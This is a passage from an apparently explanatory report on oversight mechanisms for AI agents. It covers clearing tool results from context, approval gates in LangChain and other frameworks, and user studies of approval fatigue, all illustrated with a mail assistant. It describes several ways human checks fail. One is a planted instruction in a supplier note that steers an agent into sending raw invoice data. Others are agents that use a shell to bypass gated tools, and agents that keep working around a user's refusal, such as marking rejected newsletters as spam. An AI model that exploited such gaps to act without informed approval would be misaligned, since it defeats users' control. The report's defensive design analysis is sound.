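The wording of the placeholder matters for actions that change something. In codeonym's setup, the placeholder read "please re-run the tool again if needed". That is good advice for `read_mail`, but after `send_mail` it could lead the model to send the message twice. By default the original call stays visible, so the model can tell that it tried to send the message, but not whether the attempt succeeded. If the developer also clears the arguments, the model can no longer see the recipient. Results from `send_mail` and `delete_mail` are usually short, so excluding both tools from clearing adds few tokens to the context.

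### Rules based on more than age

Several systems from 2026 choose which items to delete based on their content or how easily the agent could retrieve them. *Contexture* (2026) describes one that removes a result once a later operation makes it obsolete. For example, running the same command again replaces the earlier output, but a failed test result stays until the same test passes. The system makes these decisions without a model. In the mail example, it would probably keep the lawyer's message because no later operation replaces it, but it would also keep most of the other 49 messages for the same reason and save little space.

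*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) instead sorts results by how the agent can recover them. Its harness first removes results from tools that it can safely run again, and it never removes a result that has no recovery path. It removes a failure only if the failure is also in a log, because the model would otherwise infer that nobody had tried. Each placeholder includes instructions for recovering its result. These rules would protect the one-time password, but they would not protect the knowledge of the hold, because `read_mail` is easy to run again.

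In the scheme of Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, the agent divides its own work into labelled episodes. An exploratory episode gathers information, and an action episode changes something and lists the explorations it relied on. When the context exceeds its budget, fixed code removes content in this order:

1. It looks for finished episodes that no remaining episode depends on.
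2. It picks the oldest action episode, or the oldest exploratory one if there are no actions left.
3. It strips that episode in stages, starting with reasoning (in exploratory episodes only), then bulky results such as search listings, then smaller results, and finally the whole episode.
4. It stops as soon as the context fits.

The code removes actions first because their effects, such as file edits, persist outside the context. It never removes the user's messages, and if the context still doesn't fit, it reports the problem. An agent completed 89 tasks and processed 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions, but this result comes from only one session. The method also depends on the agent's labels. If the agent fails to list an exploration that it relied on, the code may remove it too early. Frequent small removals can also break the cache so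 often that caching costs more than it saves.

The agent can also choose what to remove. In *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, Franke (2026) let a model replace individual results with short notes while the harness archived the originals. In a debugging session followed by an unrelated task, the final prompt was 231,951 tokens, compared with 912,492 when the agent kept everything. The estimated cost fell by about two thirds, although the run took 17% longer. A second project showed no savings, and in an earlier project the quality of the work was lower. Each comparison used very few runs. The notes also carry some of the risk of summaries, since a note such as "not a newsletter" would be accurate but omit the hold.

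### What the model receives and what the log keeps

A tool result can be cleared from a request but kept in storage. LangChain's middleware edits only a copy of the messages, according to the source code in Supermodel Tools' *ContextEditingMiddleware Class*. With Anthropic's server-side clearing, the developer's program keeps the full history. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) describes an agent that also stores removed items and can later bring them back into its context.

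If the mail assistant's proposal to delete the Northgate messages led to a dispute, an investigator could find the lawyer's message in the saved history. A harness that wrote the placeholder into the saved state would have destroyed that evidence, as a summary does when it overwrites the history.

But a full history can also mislead an investigator. It would show that the assistant read about the hold and later proposed deleting the records, but not that the text about the hold was no longer in the model's context by then. The assistant would therefore seem to have disregarded the hold. To prevent this, a useful log also records what the harness removed from each request. Anthropic's report of applied edits gives the number of cleared results but does not list them. Because the API clears the oldest results first, a developer who has saved the settings and the reports can usually work out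 which were cleared.

Franke's recovery tool returns the archived result exactly as the agent first received it, without running the original tool again. An investigator needs that original result, but it may be out of date, so an agent about to delete something should also check the current state.

Keeping everything in the log creates a privacy risk, because clearing a password from the model's context does not erase it there. If a developer needs to remove a secret from the history, Anthropic advises also removing every thinking block that follows the secret's first appearance.

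### A visible gap or a wrong summary

A placeholder contains no false information about the task. Clearing old tool results could not have turned a request to suggest deletions into a request to delete, as one summary did in the inbox experiment. Semenov and Dorofeev likewise argue that their method cannot hallucinate while it shortens the history, because its code calls no model. But the agent can still guess what a missing result contained. None of these studies compared how often models act on false beliefs after clearing and after summarisation, so the case for placeholders rests more on this argument than on direct evidence.

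The argument is strongest for the user's instructions, which clearing leaves intact, and for results that the agent will have reason to reread. It is weaker for a fact like the legal hold, which the agent has no reason to look for. A summary that mentioned the hold would have been more useful than the 47 placeholders, even though the placeholders were accurate.

A harness can combine masking with summarisation. Lindenbauer and colleagues masked old results from the start and wrote a summary only after many more turns had built up. On 50 tasks with one model, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarisation alone, and the agent solved slightly more tasks than with its full history. The summariser received the original results instead of the placeholders. In the mail assistant, it might therefore have picked up the lawyer's message, if the harness had kept it.

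## How an approval gate works, and where the mechanism can fail

An approval gate can protect the mail user even after a summary has dropped the instruction to wait for confirmation, because the harness holds the tool call until a person decides.

With an approval gate, the model writes the tool call before the person decides, so the decision applies to the actual arguments rather than the model's description of them. An agent that only asks "Shall I send this?" in conversation has no gate. The user's "yes" becomes another message in the history, and the model writes the `send_mail` call afterwards. The harness then runs that call even if the recipient differs from the one in the draft the user saw. The model can also skip the question, or ask it and call the tool in the same step, as one agent did in the inbox experiment.

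### From proposed call to sent message

Suppose the mail assistant's developer gives LangChain's `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware` a policy with three entries. The entry for `send_mail` is `True`, so every call waits for a person, who can make any of the four kinds of decision. The entry for `delete_mail` allows only approval or rejection. The entry for `read_mail` is `False`, so that tool runs without review. The user now asks the assistant to write to a colleague, Anna. In LangChain's default mode, these steps follow.

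1. The model responds with a call to `send_mail`. Its arguments are Anna's address, a subject and the text of the message.
2. Before any tool runs, the middleware looks up `send_mail` in the policy and finds that it needs a decision.
3. The middleware builds a review request with the tool's name, the arguments and the allowed decisions, and passes it to a function called `interrupt`.
4. LangGraph, the software that runs LangChain's agents, suspends the run and saves its state as a checkpoint. The checkpoint includes the history and the pending call, and a thread ID identifies it.
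5. The developer's application shows the request to a person.
6. The person decides, and the application starts the agent again with the decision and the same thread ID.
7. LangGraph loads the checkpoint, and `interrupt` returns the decision to the middleware. If the person approved, the harness sends the message and adds the result to the history.
8. The model receives the longer history, and the next step begins.

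The run waits indefinitely at the fifth step, so the checkpoint has to last until the person responds. LangChain recommends storing it in a database. A checkpoint in the program's memory, which LangChain suggests only for testing, is lost when the program stops. The pending call is lost too, but the message is not sent without approval. If the application resumes with the wrong thread ID, LangGraph starts an empty conversation and the original run stays paused.

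The seventh step is more complicated than it looks. `interrupt` suspends the run by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors, and LangGraph catches it. LangChain explains that when the run resumes, LangGraph restarts the node (the block of code that contains the pause) from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs a second time. If a developer's own gate files a copy of the message in a shared folder before asking for approval, the folder ends up with two copies. LangChain therefore advises developers to put such operations after the pause or make them idempotent, which means that repeating them changes nothing further.

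A developer can also disable a custom gate by accident. `interrupt` pauses the run by raising an exception, so if the code around it catches every exception, LangGraph does not pause. Whether the message then goes out depends on what the error-handling code does next.

Other systems resume differently. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a mode in which the model writes a program that calls tools. After an approval, the program runs again from the top, but the system takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating the calls. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores the complete call and resumes from the exact point of suspension. The agent can also work on other tasks while it waits, so one unanswered request does not hold up the whole session. The mail assistant could go on sorting newsletters while the message to Anna waits, but it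 might also change something the reviewer is relying on.

### The four decisions

The model learns of a decision only through the text that the middleware puts where the tool's result would go.

| Decision | Does the tool run? | What the model receives |
| - | - | - |
| Approve | Yes, with the model's arguments | The tool's ordinary result |
| Edit | Yes, with the reviewer's arguments | A note that a reviewer replaced the call, with the arguments that ran, and then the result |
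| Reject | No | An error message with the reviewer's reason, if there is one |
| Respond | No | The reviewer's own words, as the result of a successful call |

An approval leaves no trace in the context. The model receives the same result as it would from a tool that needed no review.

After an edit, the history still contains the model's original call. If the reviewer changes the address from Anna's to Ben's, only the note shows the model that Ben received the message. The note also includes a statement that the change was intentional and an instruction not to repeat the original call. A developer can reword or remove the note. The LangChain version for JavaScript adds it only when the agent pauses separately for each call.

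A rejection blocks only the call under review. If the reviewer gives no reason, the model receives a default message saying that the tool did not run and that it should not retry unless the user asks. The instruction not to retry isn't enforced, so the model may propose the same call again, which triggers another pause, or try a tool that has no gate. LangChain suggests that reviewers say whether the agent should give up, ask a question or try something safer.

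"Respond" is instead meant for tools such as `ask_user`, which some agents have, that only ask a person a question and return the reply as the result. If the assistant asks which Anna the user means and the user types "Anna in accounts", the model should receive those words as the result of a successful call.

### Decisions that do not take effect as intended

LangChain's documentation warns of several cases in which the harness may not follow the reviewer's decision. It gives no figures for how often they occur.

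One mistake is to use "respond" to refuse an action. Suppose the reviewer sees the message to Anna, picks "respond" and types "Let's leave this for Monday." The harness does not send the message, but the model receives the reviewer's sentence as the result of a successful `send_mail` call. The model may infer from the wording that the message wasn't sent, or it may tell the user that Anna has it. The simplest policy entry, `True`, permits this mistake because it allows all four decisions. A developer can prevent it by leaving "respond" out of the allowed decisions for any tool that changes something. Recent JavaScript versions also label messages from reviewers, so the application's interface can distinguish them from real tool results.

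Conditional pauses are more dangerous. A developer can add a function called `when` to a policy entry so that the gate pauses only if the function returns true, for example only for recipients outside the user's contacts. LangGraph restarts the node when the run resumes, so the function runs again. If it now returns false, the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer and the tool runs, even if the reviewer rejected the call.

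1. The model proposes a message to an address that is not in the contacts. The condition returns true, and the run pauses.
2. While the request waits, the user's phone adds the address to the contacts.
3. The reviewer rejects the message.
4. The run resumes, and the condition now returns false.
5. The harness sends the message.

This problem affects conditions that read a clock, a database or a model's output, but not those that depend only on the call's arguments. The developer could also avoid the problem by saving the first result and reusing it. In the default mode, the middleware raises an error if the result changes for some waiting calls but not others, but this check cannot help when only one call is waiting.

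The default mode is batched review, in which the middleware pauses once for all the calls in a model response that need a decision. The application returns a list of decisions, and the middleware matches them to the calls by position. Suppose the model proposes deleting 212 newsletters and sending Anna a message in the same response. The reviewer approves the message and rejects the deletion. If the application displays the calls in a different order and returns the decisions in that order, the harness deletes the newsletters and withholds the message. The middleware can't detect the error because both decisions are valid for both tools and neither identifies the call it was meant for.

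LangChain warns that large edits may also cause the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool several times. For example, if the user wanted to inform the whole team and the reviewer cut the recipients down to Anna, the model may call `send_mail` again for the others. The gate pauses for that second call too, so the reviewer can still stop it. A reviewer who disagrees with the purpose of a message, and not just a detail, should therefore reject it with a reason.

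A tool that is missing from the policy has no gate, and a gap can appear long after the developer wrote the list. For instance, an update might add `forward_mail`. Many agents get their tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. According to LangChain's *Changelog*, version 1.4.0, released on 1 September 2026, passes on descriptive labels for these tools, including a hint that a tool is destructive. A developer can use the hint to decide which tools to gate, but a tool without the label could still run without approval.

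### What per-call review repairs

LangChain added a second mode, per-call review, in version 1.4.6 and recommends it for new agents. Each call that needs a decision gets its own pause with its own ID, and the reviewer's answer carries that ID. The order of the answers no longer matters, so it cannot cause the mix-up between the newsletters and Anna's message.

The new mode also checks each answer against a schema, a machine-readable description of the answers that pause accepts, and LangGraph rejects an invalid answer before saving it. If a reviewer edits the message and accidentally removes the address, the application can report the missing field and ask again. An edit in batched mode can replace the tool as well as its arguments, but LangChain notes that an edit in per-call mode has to keep the tool the model called. However, LangGraph skips the check on a tool's arguments if the developer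 has described them only in JSON Schema, a general data format.

Batched review also delays calls that need no approval. When LangChain's developers first built the middleware, they acknowledged that no tool could run until a person had answered every approval request from the same model response. They thought the delay mattered little, since the model cannot continue until all its tools have finished anyway. But a slow tool still starts late, whereas per-call review lets a mailbox search run while the message to Anna waits for approval.

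However, per-call review can cause an action to run twice. Suppose two messages are waiting, one to Anna and one to Ben, and the application sends both answers together. The answer for Anna is a valid approval, but the edit for Ben lacks a subject, so LangGraph reports an error. By then the harness may already have sent Anna's message, although the request to approve it still appears as pending. If the reviewer approves it again, Anna gets the message twice. A duplicate bank transfer would be more serious than a duplicate e-mail. LangChain advises developers to check every answer against its schema first or to send the answers one at a time.

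In the new mode, a `when` function whose result changes to false on resumption still overrides a rejection. Because the pause now happens inside the tool call, any middleware listed before the gate runs again up to the pause, and the position of layers that retry failed calls also matters.

### A shell that can send mail

If the mail assistant has a `run_shell` tool and can reach the mail password, it can send mail without calling `send_mail`, just as OpenClaw ran shell commands to delete mail.

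The developer could also put `run_shell` behind the gate, but the gate would then stop a command that lists a folder just as it stops one that sends mail. This is because LangChain's pauses depend on the tool and not on the literal command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how such systems involve people. The survey found that most of the 15 systems it examined ask about single commands or calls. The person answering can then get too many requests.

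The text of a command may not fully determine what it does. A reviewer might approve `python send_report.py` after reading the script, and the script could change before it runs. OpenClaw's *exec approvals* describes a defence in which OpenClaw records the exact arguments, the working directory and, where applicable, the program's path on approval. For a script, it also tries to record one local file, and it refuses to run the command if that file has changed. OpenClaw calls this protection "best-effort". The script might load a second file or read its recipients from a third, and the record may not cover either.

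For this assistant, it is better to remove the shell, or else to keep the mail password where only the `send_mail` function can read it. The gate then covers the only way the assistant can send mail.

### A condition that reads text

LangChain illustrates conditional review with two short functions. One lets a database query run without review if it begins with `SELECT`, the command for reading data. The other lets the agent write a file without review if the path begins with `/workspace/`.

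Both functions test the text of a call, but the developer cares about its effect. A `SELECT` query can call a database function that changes records, and some databases accept a second command after a semicolon, so a query might begin with `SELECT` and end by deleting a table. The path `/workspace/../secrets.txt` begins with the right folder, but the two dots mean "one folder up", so the file is outside it. The query test can also cause unnecessary pauses, for example when a query begins with `WITH` but only reads data.

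A mail developer could easily make a similar mistake by having the gate skip approval for any message whose recipient's address ends in `example.com`, the company's domain. An address at `notexample.com` also ends with those characters. Checking for `@example.com` would fix this, but the gate would still skip approval for messages to an internal address such as `partners@example.com` that forwards everything to people outside the company.

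Better parsing makes such conditions more accurate, but for the database and the folder, restricting what the agent can do is a stronger remedy. A read-only database account blocks the deletion however the query begins, and operating-system permissions can confine the agent to one folder. The condition then only decides which calls a person should review, so an error in it does less harm.

### A recipient list that changes during the pause

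On Friday, the assistant proposes emailing next year's prices to `suppliers@example.com`, a mailing list with 12 members. The reviewer looks up the list, finds nothing wrong and puts the decision off until Monday. Over the weekend, a colleague adds a competitor to the list. On Monday the reviewer approves the message, and the harness sends it with exactly the arguments the reviewer saw, so the competitor receives the prices.

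Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the facts change after someone checks them and before the program acts on them. The gate preserved the call correctly, but the call never included the list's members, so the gate did not preserve them.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that the developers had since fixed. According to the paper, the approval in 12 of them did not cover the effect that the product carried out, although nothing had changed in between. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. Advisories record only the flaws that someone found and reported, so these counts do not measure how often either failure occurs. They do show that both have occurred in deployed products, and that an approval can fail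 to match the effect without a long wait between them.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) includes a countermeasure in which a model rewrites the user's request so that the agent confirms the current state immediately before it acts. This rule is advisory, and Santos-Grueiro's results suggest that relying on the agent's initiative would be unwise. When the five models tested received no signal that an approval had lapsed, they mostly completed their tasks with unauthorised effects, even where they could have discovered the change by reading the current data.

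Santos-Grueiro proposes putting the check where the effect takes place. The service that carries out the action must confirm that the approval is still in force, that the facts behind it are still true, and that it covers this exact effect. It must also confirm that anything the action depends on is ready and that the action is arriving by a permitted route. In tests that included LangChain approval flows, services with this check enforced the declared policy. Some refused actions that had passed an earlier check but had since lost their authority.

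LangChain likewise advises that, after a long pause, the developer's code should read prices, stock levels or policies again before it changes anything. If someone might withdraw permission during the pause, the code should confirm that the permission still exists. If a withdrawal must take effect at once, the check should be made where the action happens.

For the mail assistant, the developer could replace the list's name with its 12 addresses before asking for approval. The reviewer would then see every recipient, and the competitor would not receive the message. But if the colleague had removed a supplier over the weekend, that supplier would still get the prices. Comparing the list with the approved version just before sending, and asking for approval again if it has changed, handles both cases. The tool should still send to the individual addresses, because a mail server given only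 the list's name may look up the members after the check.

### Defaults in other frameworks

Frameworks differ most in how they handle a tool that the developer has not mentioned. The table compares LangChain with Cloudflare's mode for model-written programs, the agent toolkit Strands Agents, and Eino, whose design CloudWeGo describes in *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*.

| Framework | Calls that pause | How an answer reaches its call |
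| - | - | - |
| LangChain | Tools that the developer lists | By position, or by ID in per-call mode |
| Strands Agents | Every tool except those that the developer allows | By ID |
| Cloudflare | Operations that the developer marks | By the ID of the program run |
| Eino | Tools that the developer wraps in approval code | By ID |

Like Genkit's, the approval layer in Strands Agents reverses LangChain's default. It asks about any tool that isn't on the list of allowed tools, so forgetting about `forward_mail` would only lead to an extra question. According to Strands Agents' *strands.vended interventions.hitl*, the run also aborts if the developer's function for contacting the reviewer fails. These defaults are safer for an assistant with access to real mail, although a developer who tires of the questions can turn them all off by putting a single asterisk in the list.

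Strands also has an optional trust mode, which is off by default. When it is on, a reviewer who approves a call can have the harness approve all later calls to the same tool for the rest of the session, whatever their arguments. Someone who chooses "trust" for a harmless message to Anna has also approved every later `send_mail` call, whoever the recipient is. A developer can exclude particular tools from trust, and `send_mail` and `delete_mail` are obvious candidates.

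Eino's sample code places approval in a wrapper around the tool, so the gate still applies if another agent uses the tool. This avoids a separate list that can become outdated, but a new tool still has no gate until someone wraps it. If several calls are waiting and the user answers only one, the others have to pause again, or they lose their saved state. Developers who write their own wrappers have to handle that case themselves.

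The frameworks also handle unanswered requests differently. LangGraph waits indefinitely, while Cloudflare lets the developer set an expiry. In one Cloudflare example, a request to approve an expense claim expires after seven days, and the program raises an error instead of paying. An expiry would have limited the risk from Friday's mailing list, because the assistant would have had to make a new proposal.

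### The guarantee and its assumptions

A LangChain gate guarantees that the harness will not run a call to a listed tool until the application returns a decision. This holds only if every condition gives the same result before and after the pause, no other code catches the pause, and each decision reaches the right call once. To extend the guarantee from one tool to an outcome, such as "no mail leaves without approval", the developer must also block every other way of sending mail and make sure that the approved arguments still have the same effect when the call runs.

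The gate also depends on the application to establish who made the decision. A LangChain decision contains its type and, where needed, new arguments or a message, but it doesn't identify who made it. Any code that can resume the thread can submit a decision. One of LangChain's samples, which demonstrates the format, approves every waiting call in a single line without showing it to anyone. A developer who copied that line into a real mail assistant would have a gate that pauses before each message and then approves it automatically.

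The application therefore has to authenticate the reviewer and keep the agent from submitting answers. Cloudflare's examples record who approved each request and when, and one requires several different people to approve a sensitive action. For a personal mail assistant, it would be enough to accept decisions only from the user's signed-in session, through a button that no tool can trigger.

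## Whether the person approving can judge the action

An approval gate only guarantees that the harness waits for an answer. If the mail user approves 212 deletions without looking at the list, the gate has worked as designed, but the user may still lose mail they wanted.

An approval is informed when it meets four conditions:

- The reviewer understands the effect of the action, and not only its name.
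- The reviewer has enough time to consider it.
- The reviewer has a real alternative, so that refusing does not mean giving up the whole task.
- The answer binds the action. An approval covers only what the reviewer saw, and a refusal prevents the effect.

A mail user gives informed approval if they see the sender and subject of all 212 emails, can untick three of them, and know that the harness will delete exactly the rest, but not if they just see "Allow `delete_mail`?" on the way into a meeting.

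### The argument that approval gives control

The argument for approval gates has five premises:

1. Every action that could do serious harm reaches a person.
2. The request shows the person what the action would do.
3. The person pays attention to the request.
4. The person refuses actions they do not want.
5. A refusal prevents the harm.

If all five premises hold, the agent does no serious harm without someone's informed consent. But a harmful action gets through if any one of them fails. If each premise held for 90% of harmful actions, independently of the others, the gate would stop only 59% of those actions.

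### Actions that never reach the person

An action can run without confirmation because the developer forgot to list a tool or because the user turned confirmation off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned on a "YOLO mode" that runs everything without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Six reports involved both problems.

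These counts don't measure how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people don't report sessions that went well, but they do show that users can remove an approval gate. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### Prompts that hide the effect

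Zhong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request to OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked for the file, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also included an option to skip future approval for `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Choosing that option would have let the agent use the command on any file without asking.

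*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter example in which reading the request carefully would not help. The command `make clean && make` deletes old build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because a separate file defines what "clean" does. The person approving sees the same text in both cases. They would have the same problem if the mail assistant asked to run a saved filter called "Old newsletters", which might match 212 newsletters or the entire inbox.

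An action's effect sometimes depends on what the agent did several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to build a file, `report.csv`, from the raw invoice rows instead of the totals. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

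To test what reviewers need in such cases, Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each. Each volunteer reviewed 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
| - | - | - | - |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
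| User's restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface showed a sentence above the buttons explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The sentence did not describe this as a violation, and the reviewer could open the events it was based on.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, which cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. The gain from organising them is less certain. After adjustment, the last interface had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Organising the facts brought no improvement where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 under each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.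 The researchers did not preregister their analysis. Reviewers who see an unsafe request once a month may also be less alert than the participants, for whom half the requests were unsafe.

At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes of a user's day, so even an excellent prompt works only if the gate doesn't show it too often.

### What people approve when they are asked

The fourth premise is that people refuse actions they do not want. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

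One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and left the other ten for the person to decide, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model review | Own rules |
| - | - | - | - |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
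| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, with rule-writing | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked (exploratory) | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |

In the main preregistered comparison, rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case review after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The 14.5-point gap between rules and model review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had predicted that rules would save time overall and fit people's earlier preferences better than model review, but found no reliable support for either prediction. Late in the study, Yan assigned new recruits only to the rules group, but excluding them makes the gap between rules and case-by-case review slightly larger, at 25 points.

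The rules failed mainly because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. That rate is exploratory, and it isn't directly comparable with the 40% in the first group, because people with rules saw only the actions they had asked to see.

Some approvals in the study were reasonable. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. But people in the rules group received 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or the prompt may have made it easier to agree than to refuse. No real money or messages were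 at stake, so they had little reason to refuse.

In the second group, the model referred every overreaching action to a person, and people approved 46% of them. This is a concern for any design that sends doubtful cases to a person.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of care that sets in as similar requests repeat. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to say no, but a plan may be wrong for many reasons unrelated to safety.

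Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to stop prompting by default. But even a refusal rate several times higher would let many dangerous commands through.

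A gate that sends more prompts can therefore stop fewer dangerous actions. Suppose one gate sends 200 prompts in a session and covers every dangerous action, while another sends 20 and covers 60% of them. If reviewers catch 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, and the dangerous actions are evenly spread, the first gate stops 8% of them and the second about 10%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and found a similar pattern in a simulation, where protection rose and then fell as the reviewer's load grew. Nobody has yet fitted that curve to data from real reviewers.

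Practitioners describe the same decline in their own behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline planned to read nothing and just test the result.

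About 77% of survey respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. They also consider whether the action fits the task, whether the agent works in an isolated environment and whether they could undo the damage. Some 59% said they would never give an agent access to e-mail or other personal information, which would rule out the mail assistant. These answers are self-reported, and people who answer a survey about permissions probably care about them more than most.

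Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that telling users to concentrate won't help. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the better an automated system works, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when it fails. An agent's users also have conflicting jobs, because they want the task finished but are supposed to stop it when something looks wrong. Much of the evidence in this position paper comes from older automation and chatbots, so it makes a similar loss of preparedness plausible among agent users but doesn't measure it.

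### When a refusal does not settle the matter

A practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents often try another approach after a refusal, which is useful if the new approach is harmless. But if the mail user rejects the deletion of 212 newsletters, the assistant might mark them all as spam instead. If the developer had required confirmation only for `delete_mail`, this would happen without the user's approval, and future issues would stop reaching the inbox.

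The refusal was ambiguous because the user may have meant "don't delete these" or "leave my newsletters alone". Salerno and colleagues recommend that the interface let people choose between denying a single action and ruling out an approach. The harness can block a single call, but a ban on an approach is harder to express in code and may remain advisory.

Refusing also has to be a practical option. When a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, blocks a command from Codex, Codex may ask for permission to run it outside the sandbox. The user then has to choose between lifting the protection and leaving the task unfinished. If the mail assistant offered to delete only the newsletters that the user had never opened, the user would lose much less by refusing the full list.

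### Asking less often

The simplest reply to fatigue is to ask only when the answer matters. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that first blocks whatever a "deny" rule covers, then runs whatever an "allow" rule covers, and leaves the rest to a person. The developer sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it. For a mail assistant, the result might look like this:

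| Action | Can the user undo it? | Possible harm | Gate |
| - | - | - | - |
| Search the mailbox | Nothing to undo | Low | Allow |
| Move newsletters to the bin | Yes, for 30 days | Low | Ask once for the whole batch |
| Send a message | No | Medium to high | Ask each time |
| Empty the bin | No | High | Ask, with a list of what would go |
| Forward a password-reset message | No | High | Deny |

Without the user's standing rule about confirmation, the second row could be "allow". Huang and Zhou propose a design pattern but do not test it. Its weak point is sorting actions into rows, since an action in the wrong row either annoys the user or goes unreviewed.

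A gate can also require approval of a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that stops once for approval of its plan and again when the finished code is ready to merge. People seem more willing to refuse at these points. However, a plan only describes what the agent intends to do, and a user who approves "delete last year's newsletters" has not seen which messages the agent will count as newsletters. For actions that the user cannot undo, the gate still needs to show the actual call.

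Standing rules also reduce prompts, but Yan's study suggests that they protect people only when they decide in advance whether an action is allowed, as "never read private messages" does and "ask me" does not. Yan proposes narrower rules that the system could suggest from past decisions, such as allowing messages to one frequent recipient. However, Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. A system that learns from such approvals would turn the user's inattention into a permanent permission, so it should at least ask the user to confirm the rule in plain words.

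### Undo and isolation

If the user can reverse an action, they can review it after seeing its effects. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can go back to an earlier state. YoloFS prompts the user beforehand only for access to sensitive locations, because nobody can undo a read once the agent has seen a secret.

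In 112 routine tasks, Claude Code required 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. In 11 tasks where an ordinary command secretly destroyed files, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still review them. One of these three involved a deployment script that copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original.

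Results were less favourable in a harder test by Wu and colleagues, where the agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 tasks with hidden harm and 35% of the tasks ended in damage. A person checking the held changes might have caught some of the harm the agent missed. But a long list of changed files at the end of a session can be as tiring to review as a series of prompts.

When the mail assistant moves messages to a bin, the user has 30 days to notice a mistake. Nobody can recall a sent message once it has reached the recipient's server, but the harness can first hold it in an outbox for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it. Yan suggests a similar countdown for actions that the user can reverse. With a countdown, the action goes ahead unless the user objects, so this design suits a message to a colleague better than one to a court. It also doesn't protect a user who is asleep during the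 countdown.

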